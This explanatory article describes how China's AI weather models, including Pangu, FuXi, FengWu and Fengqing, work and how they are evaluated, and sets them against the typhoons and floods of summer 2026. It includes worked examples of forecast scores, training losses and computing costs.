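# China's use of AI models to forecast weather and floods

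## The storms of summer 2026 and how weather is forecast

China's forecasters use two kinds of computer model. A physics model, or numerical weather prediction model, computes the weather by solving equations of atmospheric motion on a supercomputer. An AI weather model is a neural network trained on decades of past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one. Chinese companies, universities and the China Meteorological Administration (CMA), the national weather service, have built several AI weather models since the early 2020s. Engineers have also begun to pair AI with flood models, which turn a rain forecast into a map of the areas that will flood.

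Typhoon Dolphin struck the coast south of Shanghai on 9 August 2026. A Reuters report published two days later, *China bets on AI weather forecasting as extreme weather intensifies* (Hall and Yang, 2026), described how three Chinese AI weather models had run alongside physics models as the storm approached. The three were FengWu from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Pangu from Huawei, and FuXi from Fudan University. The AI models were faster and cheaper to run, but less accurate at predicting a storm's strength. Sun Zhi, technology chief of Techwind, which develops industrial uses for FengWu, told Reuters that FengWu had predicted Dolphin's landfall five days ahead, to within 30 minutes and 30 km. Techwind has a commercial interest in that figure. Sun Zhi also cited it after the event and for only one storm, so it is weak evidence of FengWu's usual error.

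Four days before the Reuters report, *Climate Gambit* (Sun, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, described GAST, a "super brain" for flood control. GAST, a model from Xi'an University of Technology, takes a rain forecast as input and computes how water spreads over streets and slopes. The article's speed and accuracy figures came from the team that built the model.

FengWu forecasts the weather from the state of the atmosphere, and GAST uses the forecast to map flooding. Officials then use the map to decide whether to release water or move people. China used all three steps in the summer of 2026.

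### The typhoon season

CMA had expected a busy year. In an outlook of 1 April, which Du (2026), in *China launches first operational 24-hour typhoon rapid intensification forecast model*, relayed, it predicted that the year would bring 24 to 26 typhoons in the north-western Pacific, including the South China Sea, and that 7 to 9 of them would reach the Chinese coast. (Chinese counts include every tropical storm whose sustained wind reaches about 17 metres per second. Other services reserve the word "typhoon" for stronger ones.)

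Seven typhoons had made landfall in China by the end of September, at the bottom of CMA's forecast range, but the total number of typhoons exceeded its range. The year's 32nd typhoon formed on 7 November, according to a CMA notice carried in Xinhua's *今年台风个数创21世纪新高* (2026). That is the most this century, above the previous record of 31 in 2013 and the average of 24.3. None of the nine typhoons that formed between 1 September and 9 November hit China.

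Outlooks for shorter periods were further off. In mid-July the State Council, China's cabinet, warned of five or six further typhoons by the end of August, as Zhang (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post. Thirteen more had formed by 1 September. The AI weather models in the Reuters report follow storms that already exist, which is a different problem from estimating how many a season will bring. Sun Zhi conceded that the models remain untested on slow climate developments such as El Niño, the warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every few years.

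El Niño was a major reason for the high number of typhoons. Gu Wei, chief forecaster at the National Climate Center, explained in Xinhua's *今年何以成为台风“大年”* (2026) that the developing El Niño had shifted the subtropical high northward. The winds around this large area of high pressure over the western Pacific steer typhoons. Its shift made the belt of converging winds where typhoons form unusually active, over water that was already warmer than normal. Gu saw no evidence that typhoons are becoming more frequent, though they have been getting stronger, especially since 1980.

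Maysak, the first typhoon to reach China in the summer of 2026, arrived in early July. It moved slowly, held together over land and rained for days on Guangxi, the region that borders Vietnam. On 21 August, the cities of Nanning and Guigang announced that the flooding had left 159 people dead and 10 missing (Zhang, 2026, *Typhoon-triggered flooding leaves 159 dead, 10 missing in Guangxi*). The collapse of two reservoirs, Liulan and Yunbiao, accounted for 107 of the dead and 7 of the missing. A later national count, reported in Beijing Daily's *两部门发布前三季度全国自然灾害情况* (2026), put the dead and missing across all of Guangxi at 176.

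Bavi came ashore at Yuhuan, on the coast of Zhejiang province, at about 11:20 p.m. on 11 July, with winds of 40 metres per second. By 8 a.m. that day the province had moved nearly 1.72 million people, according to Xinhua's *Typhoon Bavi makes landfall in east China's Zhejiang* (2026). Officials had therefore acted on a forecast at least fifteen hours before landfall. Over the following days, moisture from Bavi fed floods far to the north, in Jilin, Liaoning and Hebei.

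Noul followed on 26 July, landing at Huidong in Guangdong province. With winds of 45 metres per second, it was the strongest typhoon to land in China during the season. The authorities evacuated 715,351 people, according to Global Times' *Typhoon Noul hits S.China's Guangdong, forcing evacuation of 715,351 people* (2026).

Dolphin landed on 9 August at about 5:30 p.m., again at Yuhuan, with winds of 42 metres per second, according to Xinhua's *Typhoon Dolphin lands in Zhejiang on China's eastern coast* (2026). The Straits Times' *Typhoon Dolphin hits China’s east coast, over 1 million evacuated* (2026) reported that more than a million people left their homes and Shanghai's airports cancelled 1,500 flights. Dolphin brought Zhejiang more rain than any other typhoon since 1949. The storm then moved inland, met cold air from the north and did severe damage in Henan, hundreds of kilometres from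 the sea.

Several storms overlapped in late August. Typhoon Narra circled almost in place over the gulf between Guangxi and Vietnam. On 25 August, 14 rivers in Guangxi were above their warning levels, with one gauge 7.69 metres over, according to Xinhua's *Rainstorms, typhoons hit multiple Chinese regions, trigger flood responses* (2026). The Mingjiang reached its highest peak since measurements began in 1953.

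Three days later Saudel landed at Yuhuan, in the same subdistrict that Bavi and Dolphin had hit. Forecasters had no earlier record of three typhoons hitting the same subdistrict in one year. Saudel then turned south-west, went back to sea near Hainan, regained strength and landed again in Fujian on 3 September. Forecasters have more chances to make errors when a storm lasts this long. Officials at a CMA briefing said that Bavi, Dolphin and Saudel had each lasted more than 12 days, about twice as long as a typhoon usually does, according to Quanzhou Evening News' *中国气象局：今年以来生成台风数较常年显著偏多约8个* (2026).

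The government's preliminary tally for January to September is the fullest account of the damage. Typhoons left 235 people dead or missing and cost 104.22 billion yuan, with Saudel's losses still under assessment. All natural disasters together cost 199.36 billion yuan, about $29.9 billion. According to Reuters' *China's natural disaster losses hit $30 billion in first nine months* (2026), total losses were 8% lower than a year earlier, but the number of dead and missing rose from 742 to 1,162. Almost half of the 1,162 were victims of a debris flow, not caused by a typhoon, that began in Nepal on 26 August and buried a border post in Tibet.

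Rainfall over China as a whole was only 1.6% above normal, but locally, 49 rivers rose to record levels. Noul had the strongest winds, although Maysak caused most of the deaths, through its rain and the failure of two reservoirs. Even a good forecast of a typhoon's path and strength would not have shown how much rain would fall above each dam, which was the main question in Guangxi.

### From observations to a forecast

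Every forecast starts with measurements. At a news conference in October, Zhang Fanghua, chief forecaster at CMA's National Meteorological Center, listed the main sources as the Fengyun weather satellites, radar, and automatic ground stations across the country (China Daily, *AI-enhanced weather forecasting boosts disaster preparedness in China*, 2026). They supply data on temperature, air pressure, wind speed and precipitation.

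Weather observations have large gaps. Ground stations are plentiful in eastern China but almost absent over the open Pacific, where typhoons spend most of their time. Satellites cover the ocean, but they measure radiation, and meteorologists have to infer temperature and moisture from it. To fill the gaps, a weather service takes the forecast it ran a few hours earlier and corrects it with the new measurements. The result is the initial state, the best estimate of the atmosphere when a new forecast starts.

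The correction is a weighted average. Suppose the earlier forecast puts the temperature at some point at 28 °C, with a typical error of 1 °C, and a thermometer there reads 29 °C, with a typical error of 0.5 °C. If the two errors are independent, the best estimate weights each value by one over its squared error. That gives the forecast a weight of 1 and the thermometer a weight of 4:

(1 × 28 + 4 × 29) / 5 = 28.8 °C

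Weather services do this for millions of values at once. They also use each measurement to adjust estimates for the surrounding area, so a pressure reading on an island changes the estimate for the sea nearby.

Next, the physics model divides the atmosphere into boxes, each with its own wind, temperature, pressure and humidity. It uses the laws that govern motion, heat and moisture to compute how those values will change over the next few minutes, then repeats the calculation from the result. With ten-minute steps, a ten-day forecast takes 1,440 rounds. Smaller boxes make the forecast more detailed but take far more computing time. The model uses approximate formulas to represent anything smaller than a box, such as a single thundercloud. Li Qinglan, who leads a typhoon research team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told Du that physics models do poorly on a typhoon's strength, which depends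 on the structure of its inner core, because the boxes are coarse and the formulas are approximate.

In the last step, human forecasters compare the output of several models, weigh it against their own experience and decide what to announce. Zhang called this a "joint diagnosis".

### What an AI weather model replaces

An AI weather model replaces the middle step. It takes an initial state and predicts the state some hours later, without solving the equations of motion. Its output then becomes the next input, so if each step covers six hours, forty steps produce a ten-day forecast. Training takes the most computation, but developers finish it beforehand, so a new forecast takes minutes or less on modest hardware, while a physics model needs a supercomputer for much longer. AI weather models use different network designs, which explain some of their strengths.

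The other steps in forecasting stay the same. Like a physics model, an AI weather model needs an initial state, which is usually produced with the help of a short forecast from a physics model. If the initial state puts a typhoon in the wrong place, the AI forecast starts with that error.

An AI weather model also needs a record of past weather to train on. Raw observations from forty years ago are unsuitable because instruments have changed and coverage was patchy. Developers instead use a reanalysis, a consistent reconstruction of past weather that a weather service makes by running one modern system over decades of old observations. That system also contains a physics model. AI weather models therefore depend on physics models for both their training data and the initial state of every forecast. A country that switched off its physics models would soon be short of initial states.

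This is one reason to doubt that AI will replace physics models soon. Hall and Yang expected the two to keep running side by side for some time, and some Chinese forecasters combine them. Niu Zeyi of CMA's Shanghai Typhoon Institute said at the October news conference that AI models do best at predicting the position and shape of the subtropical high, which steers typhoons. Niu's team combined that strength with a physics model in a hybrid system for forecasting typhoons.

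### How to tell whether a forecast was good

Claims about forecasts mean little without the lead time, which is the time between the start of a forecast and the moment it describes. Niu said that the hybrid model "made an accurate call" on Bavi 108 hours, or four and a half days, in advance. That would be useful to anyone planning an evacuation, but the statement doesn't specify how many kilometres of error count as accurate. People on the ground also have less time than the lead time suggests, because the model has to finish running and forecasters have to study the result, though a fast model shortens the delay.

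Small errors in the initial state grow with lead time, and no one knows exactly what they are. Forecasters therefore run an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different initial states. If a typhoon comes ashore in Zhejiang in 40 of 50 forecasts and in Fujian in the other 10, the chance of landfall in Fujian is roughly one in five, provided that the ensemble's spread is realistic. A single forecast would show only one landfall and not the uncertainty about it. AI weather models need so little computing power to run that they make large ensembles practical.

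The basic measure of accuracy for typhoon forecasts is track error, the distance between the forecast centre and the observed centre at the same moment. It differs from the error in the landfall point. If a storm moves at 20 km an hour and a forecast has the path exactly right but runs three hours late, the track error is 60 km, yet the forecast landfall is on the right stretch of coast. Techwind's 30 km figure for Dolphin refers to the landfall point, so it is not directly comparable with an average track error.

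A typhoon's intensity is its maximum sustained wind speed, which is averaged over two minutes in China, ten in Japan and one in the United States. The same storm can therefore have three official intensities, so a comparison between models is fair only if it uses the same averaging period throughout. Rapid intensification, a rise of at least 15 metres per second in 24 hours or 10 in 12 hours, is the change meteorologists most want to predict, but they often miss it.

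Developers of global models usually report the anomaly correlation, which compares departures from normal weather. The subtraction matters because anyone can predict that Guangdong will be hotter than Jilin in July. If *f* is the forecast departure from normal at a place and *o* the observed one, the score, in its simplest form, is

sum of (*f* × *o*) / √(sum of *f*² × sum of *o*²)

A perfect match scores 1, and a forecast whose departures from normal are unrelated to the real ones scores about 0. Suppose three cities turn out 3 °C above normal, 2 °C below normal and exactly normal. A forecast of +2, −1 and +1 scores (6 + 2 + 0) / √(6 × 13), or about 0.91. Forecasts are commonly considered skilful while the score stays above 0.6, and developers use that threshold when they say a model is skilful for ten days or more.

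Anomaly correlation does not penalize a model that places every high and low correctly but makes them all too weak by the same proportion. A forecast of +1.5, −1 and 0 for the same three cities scores a perfect 1, although it predicts only half of each departure. A model can therefore easily have a high anomaly correlation and still forecast typhoon intensity poorly.

Rain needs another kind of score, because the question is usually whether it will pass some limit, such as 50 mm in a day. The threat score divides the hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. Say that heavy rain falls at 100 weather stations, that the forecast had named 120, and that 60 stations are on both lists. There are 60 hits, 40 misses (stations that got heavy rain without a forecast of it) and 60 false alarms, so the score is

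60 / (60 + 40 + 60) = 0.375

Stations that stayed dry as predicted do not count, because otherwise a forecast of no heavy rain anywhere would look excellent on most days.

A score of 0.375 is better than it sounds. If a model predicts a band of rain with the right shape and amount but places it 50 km too far north, the score counts that one error twice, as misses along the southern edge and false alarms along the northern one. The score also weights misses and false alarms equally. A more cautious forecaster who names only 65 stations and gets 45 of them right has 55 misses and 20 false alarms, which also gives 45 / 120, or 0.375. But a reservoir operator who followed the first forecast would have lowered the water several times for nothing, while one who followed the cautious one would have had a full reservoir when more of the storms arrived.

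A forecast that misplaces rain by 50 kilometres can put it over the wrong river, and a flood model cannot detect the error. Forecasters respond by narrowing the forecast area as the expected time of the rain approaches. Cai Yiyou, deputy head of a district weather bureau in Fujian, said at the October news conference that the bureau issues forecasts 12, 6 and 2 hours ahead so that officials can choose which places to guard, position rescue teams and start moving people. The last stage is nowcasting, or forecasting the next few hours, which relies mainly on radar and satellite images of rain that is already falling.

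## How Pangu, FuXi and FengWu compute a forecast

Pangu, FuXi and FengWu forecast global weather a week or two ahead, unlike nowcasting systems, and compute each forecast one time step at a time. All three were trained on ERA5, a reanalysis by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose physics model is the usual benchmark. They differ most in how they keep small errors from growing over many steps.

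### One step forward

Pangu starts from a snapshot of the atmosphere on a grid with a point every quarter of a degree, about 28 km at the equator. Its designers at Huawei, Bi, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks*, chose 69 variables for each point. Five quantities repeat at 13 levels, from near the ground to about 20 km up: temperature, humidity, two components of wind, and geopotential, which records how high one must go for the air pressure to fall to a given value. Four more variables describe the surface, namely temperature, two wind components and pressure at sea level. The snapshot therefore contains

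721 × 1,440 × 69 = 71,638,560

or about 72 million numbers. (The grid has 721 rows of latitude, one more than 720, because it includes both poles.)

Pangu's 69 variables do not include rain, and FengWu's original version does not predict it either. FuXi predicts the amount that falls in each six-hour step, so it is the only one of the three original models that could supply a flood model with rainfall directly. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) left Pangu out of its rainfall comparison because Pangu does not predict rain.

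The network first compresses the snapshot. It divides the upper-air data into blocks of four by four grid points and two levels, and the surface data into squares of four by four points. It then turns each block or square into a list of 192 numbers, which gives 8 × 360 × 181 lists, about 521,000.

The main part of Pangu is a transformer, the type of network that underlies chatbots. In each of 16 layers, it updates every block with a weighted mixture of other blocks, and it computes the weights from the blocks' contents. Humid air over the South China Sea can therefore change the forecast for the coast beside it. Comparing all 521,000 blocks with one another would involve about 270 billion pairs, so the network compares only blocks in the same window of up to 144. The windows shift by half their width from one layer to the next so that information can cross their edges.

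Transformers for images usually treat a pattern the same way wherever it occurs, which suits photographs. On this grid, however, neighbouring points at the same latitude are 28 km apart at the equator and 14 km apart at 60° north, so Bi and colleagues gave the network separate adjustable terms for different latitudes and heights. Points at the same latitude and height share these terms, because the spacing does not change with longitude.

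Finally, the network expands the blocks into a full grid of the same 69 variables at a later time. The output has the same form as the input, so it can serve as the next input. If X(t) is the state at time t, Δ the length of a step, F the network, and a hat marks a prediction, the forecast is

X̂(t + Δ) = F(X(t))

X̂(t + 2Δ) = F(X̂(t + Δ))

and so on to the end.

FuXi and FengWu repeat the same kind of step with different inputs. FuXi takes two states six hours apart, which also show how the weather is changing (Lei Chen, Zhong and colleagues, *FuXi*, 2023). Each state has 70 variables, and the two together contain about 145 million numbers. FengWu takes a single state with 37 levels, which makes 189 variables and about 196 million numbers (Kang Chen, Han and colleagues, *FengWu*, 2023).

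FengWu also treats its variables as different kinds of data, much as some AI systems process pictures and text separately before combining them. Six encoders, networks that compress their input, separately handle temperature, humidity, geopotential, each of the two wind components and the surface variables. A transformer combines their outputs, and six decoders turn the result into forecasts. According to Kang Chen and colleagues, earlier models had stacked all the variables together as if they were one kind of data.

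### Why the forecasts come out smooth

A network starts with random parameters. During training, a computer feeds it a past state from ERA5, compares its prediction with the state that ERA5 gives for the later time, and adjusts the parameters to shrink the difference. Each of Pangu's networks has about 64 million of them. The formula that measures the difference is called the loss, and a common choice is the squared error weighted by latitude:

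loss = 1 / (C × H × W) × sum over c, i, j of a(i) × (X̂(c,i,j) − X(c,i,j))²

a(i) = H × cos φ(i) / sum of cos φ over all H latitudes

Here c runs over the C variables, i over the H latitudes and j over the W longitudes, and φ(i) is the latitude of row i. The weight a(i) corrects for the grid narrowing towards the poles. A point at 60° represents half the area of one on the equator, so it gets half the weight.

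A blurred forecast scores better on squared error when the outcome is uncertain. For example, a narrow band of 30 m/s wind might be equally likely to cross any one of three neighbouring grid points, with 10 m/s wind at the other two. A forecast that places the band at one point is exactly right a third of the time. Otherwise it is 20 m/s too high at one point and 20 m/s too low at another, a total squared error of 800, so its average is about 533. A forecast of 16.7 m/s at all three points always has a total squared error of about 267, half that average, even though none of the points will have 16.7 m/s wind.

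Google's GraphCast and the main version of ECMWF's AI model use squared error, but the Pangu and FuXi teams trained their models on absolute error. This makes the best forecast the median outcome instead of the average. In this example, the median is 10 m/s at every point, so the forecast contains no strong wind. Its total absolute error is 20, compared with an average of 26.7 for a forecast that puts the strong wind at one point.

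FengWu has a third kind of loss. For each value it predicts both a best estimate μ and an uncertainty σ, as if the outcome x followed a bell curve. Leaving out a constant, the loss for one value is

(x − μ)² / (2σ²) + ln σ

If the estimate is off by 2, a σ of 1 gives a loss of 2, a σ of 2 gives 1.19, and a σ of 10 gives 2.32. The loss is lowest when σ matches the size of the network's usual error. Errors in hard-to-predict variables then count for less, because they are divided by a larger σ, and the designers don't have to choose a weight for each of 189 variables. Bi and colleagues had to derive such weights from an early training run, getting 3.00 for geopotential and 0.54 for the north–south wind. But for any given σ, the best μ is still the average outcome, so this loss doesn't prevent smoothing either.

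Bi and colleagues found that Pangu's three-day maps had smoother contours than those of ECMWF's physics model. They also compared the strongest values in both models' forecasts with the strongest in ERA5, and found that both models predicted extremes that were too weak. Their preprint, *Pangu-Weather* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2022), reported that Pangu's shortfall generally grew with lead time, while the physics model's stayed much the same.

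Smoothing can also improve a model's test scores. Many tests use the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error, which rewards blurring as the training loss does. McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026) warned in *WP-MIP* that this gives AI models a "potentially superficial advantage" over physics models. Like the threat score, the root-mean-square error penalizes a misplaced storm twice, once where it was forecast and once where it occurred. An AI model that smooths the storm away is penalized only for missing it.

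### How errors grow, and three ways to limit them

Suppose that each step adds a new error ε and multiplies the existing error by g, because small differences in the atmosphere tend to grow. After n steps, if the errors all push the same way, the total is

ε × (1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ⁻¹)

With g = 1.1, four six-hour steps give a total error of 4.64ε. A network that covers the same 24 hours in one step is more accurate if its error is less than 4.64ε.

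A second problem appears after the first step, when the network has to work from its own slightly wrong and slightly smooth output. In basic training, its inputs are all real states from ERA5. Lei Chen and colleagues pointed out that in a long forecast the input can drift away from anything in the training data until the results are unrealistic. Physics models repeat their steps far more often, but their equations restrict what can happen next.

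Huawei's answer was to take fewer steps. Bi and colleagues trained four Pangu networks, with steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, and always use the longest one that fits. A 56-hour forecast runs as

24 + 24 + 6 + 1 + 1

which is five steps instead of 56. A seven-day forecast takes seven steps, where the one-hour network alone would need 168. When the team tried each network by itself on weather from March 2018, accuracy fell dramatically with the one-hour network and much less with the 24-hour one. They did not go beyond 24 hours because longer steps were much harder to learn.

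With this method, a 72-hour forecast takes three steps but a 71-hour forecast takes eight (24 + 24 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 3 + 1 + 1), and the 71-hour forecast is clearly worse for some variables, such as humidity. Forecasts for consecutive hours also come from different chains of networks, so they may be inconsistent with each other, which matters to anyone who wants to follow a storm hour by hour.

FuXi always uses a six-hour step but switches between three networks as the forecast proceeds. Google's researchers had found with GraphCast that training a network on long chains of its own predictions makes it better at long lead times but worse at short ones. To deal with this trade-off, Lei Chen and colleagues trained one basic network and then adapted it into FuXi-Short for days 0 to 5, FuXi-Medium for days 5 to 10 and FuXi-Long for days 10 to 15. Each runs for 20 steps, and the second and third start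 from the last output of the network before them.

The team adapted FuXi-Short by gradually lengthening the training chains from 2 steps to 12. They then trained FuXi-Medium, starting from FuXi-Short's parameters and using its forecasts as inputs, so the training included the kind of error FuXi-Medium's inputs would contain in use. Running FuXi-Short afresh each time would have taken too much memory, so the team saved its five-day forecasts for 2012 to 2017 on a hard disk and used those.

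FengWu uses a single network and a store of its own past predictions, called a replay buffer. If the buffer holds a prediction for noon on some day in 1998, for example, FengWu can take it as input during training and predict the weather at 6 p.m. The computer corrects the network against ERA5 for 6 p.m. and adds the new prediction to the buffer, where it can later become the input for a midnight prediction. Training mixes these inputs with real states from ERA5, and old entries are removed when the buffer is full. The network thus trains on flawed inputs from many lead times without the computer having to hold a long chain of steps in memory at once. In a comparison by Kang Chen and colleagues, removing the buffer made the long-range forecasts significantly worse.

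### The original tests

The main results for all three models date from 2022 and 2023. Each team tested its model on weather from 2018, which it had kept out of the training data. The teams used ERA5 data both to start the forecasts and to check their accuracy.

Pangu had a lower error than ECMWF's physics model for every variable tested, at every lead time up to seven days. One common test variable is the geopotential at 500 hectopascals, which shows the highs and lows about 5.5 km up. Pangu's typical five-day error was 296.7 m²/s², against 333.7 for the physics model, equivalent to height errors of about 30 and 34 metres. Pangu's forecasts were usually as accurate as physics forecasts with 10 to 15 hours less lead time. Upper-air data for December 2018 were missing because of a server failure at ECMWF.

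With the usual skill threshold of 0.6 in anomaly correlation, FuXi's forecasts of the same geopotential variable stayed skilful for 10.5 days, compared with 9.25 days for ECMWF's single high-resolution physics forecast. For temperature near the ground, the figures were 14.5 days for FuXi and 10 days for ECMWF.

Lei Chen and colleagues also compared FuXi with the average of ECMWF's ensemble, which is a harder test. An ensemble average is smooth, like the output of a trained network, so smoothness gives neither much of an advantage. FuXi was ahead for the first nine days and slightly behind after that. Across 240 combinations of variable and lead time, it had the lower root-mean-square error in 54% and the higher anomaly correlation in 68%. The team cautioned that the correlation result might overstate FuXi's skill, because they had defined normal weather using ERA5, the data FuXi was trained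 on. A near tie with the ensemble average is still impressive for a single forecast, but it is a smaller achievement than FuXi's lead over the high-resolution forecast suggests.

FengWu was more accurate than GraphCast on 80% of 880 targets, which consist of 22 variables at each of the 40 six-hour steps in a ten-day forecast. The two models were about equally accurate for the first five days, except on temperature near the ground, and FengWu was more accurate after that. At ten days, its root-mean-square error in 500-hectopascal geopotential was 651 m²/s², 11% lower than GraphCast's 733. Some of that improvement could come from smoother forecasts, since blurring can lower this error even if the forecast places weather systems no more accurately.

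FengWu's forecasts remained skilful for 10.75 days on geopotential and 11.5 days on temperature near the ground. FuXi's figure for temperature near the ground was 14.5 days, but that doesn't show FuXi is better. Neither paper tested the two models side by side, and anomaly correlation, the measure of skill, depends on what counts as normal. Kang Chen and colleagues warned that an hourly baseline can give much higher scores than the daily one they used for FengWu.

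A more serious weakness is that the AI forecasts start from ERA5, which appears about five days late and so can include observations that arrive slowly. ECMWF's physics model has to start with whatever observations are available at the time. Kang Chen and colleagues acknowledged that this favours AI models in comparisons with physics models, though not with one another. Bi and colleagues wrote that Pangu's performance on data other than reanalysis needed further study.

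*WeatherBench 2* (2023), a public benchmark, later evaluated Pangu on data from 2020 instead of 2018. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025) notes that Pangu and GraphCast outperform ECMWF's physics model in that benchmark. The benchmark also includes versions of both AI models that start from the analyses ECMWF produces in real time.

He and Chan (2025), in *A study of the extended-range weather forecasts by artificial intelligence models Pangu-Weather*, reviewed live forecasts from Pangu and FengWu for 10 to 15 days ahead, focusing on eastern and southern China. They found that the models may add a couple of days to the ten-day forecast range, but only in certain categories of skill. Because the forecasts were live, this finding reflects the conditions in which forecasters work.

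### Newer models from Europe and the United States

ECMWF's AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), entered regular service on 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). ECMWF supports it around the clock alongside its physics model. Lang, Alexe and colleagues trained it on ECMWF's operational analyses as well as ERA5, which makes the training data closer to the data it uses in daily forecasting (*AIFS*, 2024). An operational version of Google's GraphCast had similar extra training, on analyses from 2016 to 2021. *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (2026) runs that version alongside an operational version of FengWu.

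Google has since moved from single forecasts to ensembles. GenCast is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into one plausible future state. Repeating this with different noise produces the members of the ensemble. Each member can keep a sharp storm in one place instead of averaging over several possible locations. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet, 2023) reports that the model was more skilful than ECMWF's physics ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 targets.

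*Learning to Advect* (2026) compares models including FuXi, Pangu and both of Google's. The table gives their anomaly correlation for temperature about 1.5 km above sea level in 2020.

| Model | 3 days | 5 days | 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuXi | 0.952 | 0.880 | 0.552 |
| GraphCast | 0.955 | 0.885 | 0.478 |
| Pangu | 0.944 | 0.864 | 0.447 |
| ECMWF physics model | 0.930 | 0.843 | 0.420 |
| GenCast, one member | 0.919 | 0.816 | 0.385 |

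FuXi and GraphCast are almost equally accurate at three and five days. At ten days FuXi is clearly more accurate, as one would expect from a model with a separate network for days 5 to 10. Pangu is less accurate than both but more accurate than the physics model throughout.

GenCast's last place is weak evidence about its quality. The table uses only one member of its ensemble, which predicts a single sharp version of events and gets the full penalty when it is wrong. The ensemble as a whole is meant to be judged by how well its spread of outcomes matches reality. The same table would also make a single physics forecast look worse than it is.

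Google's later model WN-C improves on GenCast for 99.8% of combinations of variable and level, according to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*. The test scored the whole ensemble, and the gain equaled 12 hours of lead time at one day and 17 hours at seven days. That is about as large as Pangu's original lead over ECMWF's physics model, though the two tests used different scores. The 2023 versions of Pangu and FuXi compare well with GraphCast, which is of the same generation, but Google has improved its forecasts considerably since then.

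None of these comparisons includes AIFS, WN-C and all three Chinese models. The closest to a common standard is a project supported by the World Meteorological Organization and described by McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues. Participants produce 122 ten-day forecasts spread over 2024, a year chosen because many AI models had trained on data up to 2022. In one part, every model starts from the same ECMWF analysis, which removes the advantage of a better initial state. Eleven institutions had contributed by mid-2026, including CMA and ECMWF but not Huawei, Fudan University or the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

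The project's first results confirm that AI models produce very accurate ten-day forecasts but smooth the weather in physically unrealistic ways. Hybrids of AI and physics models did well. They usually steer the physics model towards the AI forecast of large-scale patterns, such as the position of a subtropical high, while the physics model fills in local detail and extremes.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory followed FengWu with FengWu-GHR, which has a 9 km grid and makes skilful forecasts up to 11 days ahead, according to *Improving Global Weather and Ocean Wave Forecast with Large Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Its finer grid can represent smaller storms, but its forecasts stay skilful only a quarter of a day longer than the original FengWu's.

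FuXi's designers had named its dependence on a physics model for the initial state as a limitation, and its successor aims to remove that dependence. *FuXi Weather* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that uses machine learning to go from observations to a forecast. The team included a CMA scientist.

CMA and Fudan also entered a joint team in ECMWF's AI Weather Quest, a contest in forecasting weeks ahead that AIFS also entered. According to ECMWF's *Newsletter #187*, the first two rounds suggest that at that range machine learning improves on physics models mainly for rainfall, and that for temperature and pressure it adds little beyond correcting the physics models' output.

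### The cost of training and the cost of a forecast

The training costs of the three models differ enormously. In the table, a processor-day is one graphics processor running for one day.

| Model | Training | Processor-days |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu | 192 V100 processors for 16 days, for each of four networks | 12,288 |
| FengWu | 32 A100 processors for 17 days | 544 |
| FuXi | 8 A100 processors for 30 hours, then about 2 days for each of three networks | 58 |

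The A100's peak speed is about 2.6 times that of the older V100, which explains a small part of the gap. Most of it comes from how much data each network processed. Each Pangu network trained on a state for every hour from 1979 to 2017 and went through the full set 100 times, or about 34 million examples. FuXi's basic training used six-hourly states and 320,000 examples, or about six passes. Even so, Bi and colleagues found that Pangu's networks were still improving when training ended.

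Once trained, Pangu takes 1.4 seconds to compute a 24-hour step on one V100 GPU, so a ten-day forecast takes about 14 seconds. FengWu takes less than 30 seconds on an A100. Bi and colleagues report that ECMWF's physics model takes several hours on a supercomputer with hundreds of nodes, which makes Pangu more than 10,000 times faster.

Energy is a better basis for comparison than time, because a supercomputer uses many processors at once. Kang Chen and colleagues estimated that a ten-day FengWu forecast uses 12 kilojoules and that one member of ECMWF's physics ensemble uses 26.6 megajoules, roughly 2,000 times as much. *Beyond Resolution* (2025) puts the energy use of AIFS at about one-thousandth that of conventional systems. However, the physics model also produces many variables that the AI models leave out.

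By the same estimate, using FengWu in place of physics forecasts would soon save as much energy as its training used. Training took 544 processor-days, or about 19 gigajoules at the 0.4 kilowatts per processor that Kang Chen and colleagues assumed. Some 700 ten-day physics forecasts would use the same amount of energy, and a 51-member ensemble running twice a day produces about that many in a week. The training total excludes cooling, failed experiments and the computing ECMWF had already done to produce ERA5.

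## Fengqing, the national weather service's own model

Pangu, FuXi and FengWu came from outside the weather service. Fengqing is CMA's own global AI weather model, built with Tsinghua University in Beijing. According to slides from the China Meteorological Administration (2025), CMA launched Fengqing on 18 June 2024 with two other models, and together the three forecast up to 60 days ahead. Fenglei covers the next few hours, Fengqing the next two weeks and Fengshun the weeks after that.

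One reason to build a global model was to control the technology. Bi and Dai (2025), in *Breakthrough progress and scientific value of artificial intelligence in weather forecasting*, count China's full control over it among Fengqing's four main innovations. Dai is deputy director of CMA's National Meteorological Center, whose staff helped build the model, so this is an insider's account. The center had worked with Tsinghua before, on the model that became Fenglei.

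Pangu, FuXi and FengWu were trained on ERA5, a European reanalysis. Xinmin Weekly (2024) reported that FuXi's team planned to build a Chinese reanalysis and end its reliance on foreign training data. CMA already had its own reanalysis, CRA, and trained Fengqing on 39 years of it, which gave the agency control over the training data. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) have since described a newer version in *The CMA Global Atmospheric Reanalysis Version 1.5 (CRA1.5)*. Like ERA5, the new version relies on a physics model.

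### Inside the model

Fengqing's first version has the same 69 variables as Pangu, on a grid of about 25 km. Like FuXi, it starts from two states of the atmosphere six hours apart. It has 3 billion parameters, about twelve times as many as Pangu's four networks combined. Bi and Dai report that it produces a 15-day forecast in under three minutes, which is about three seconds for each of the 60 six-hourly states.

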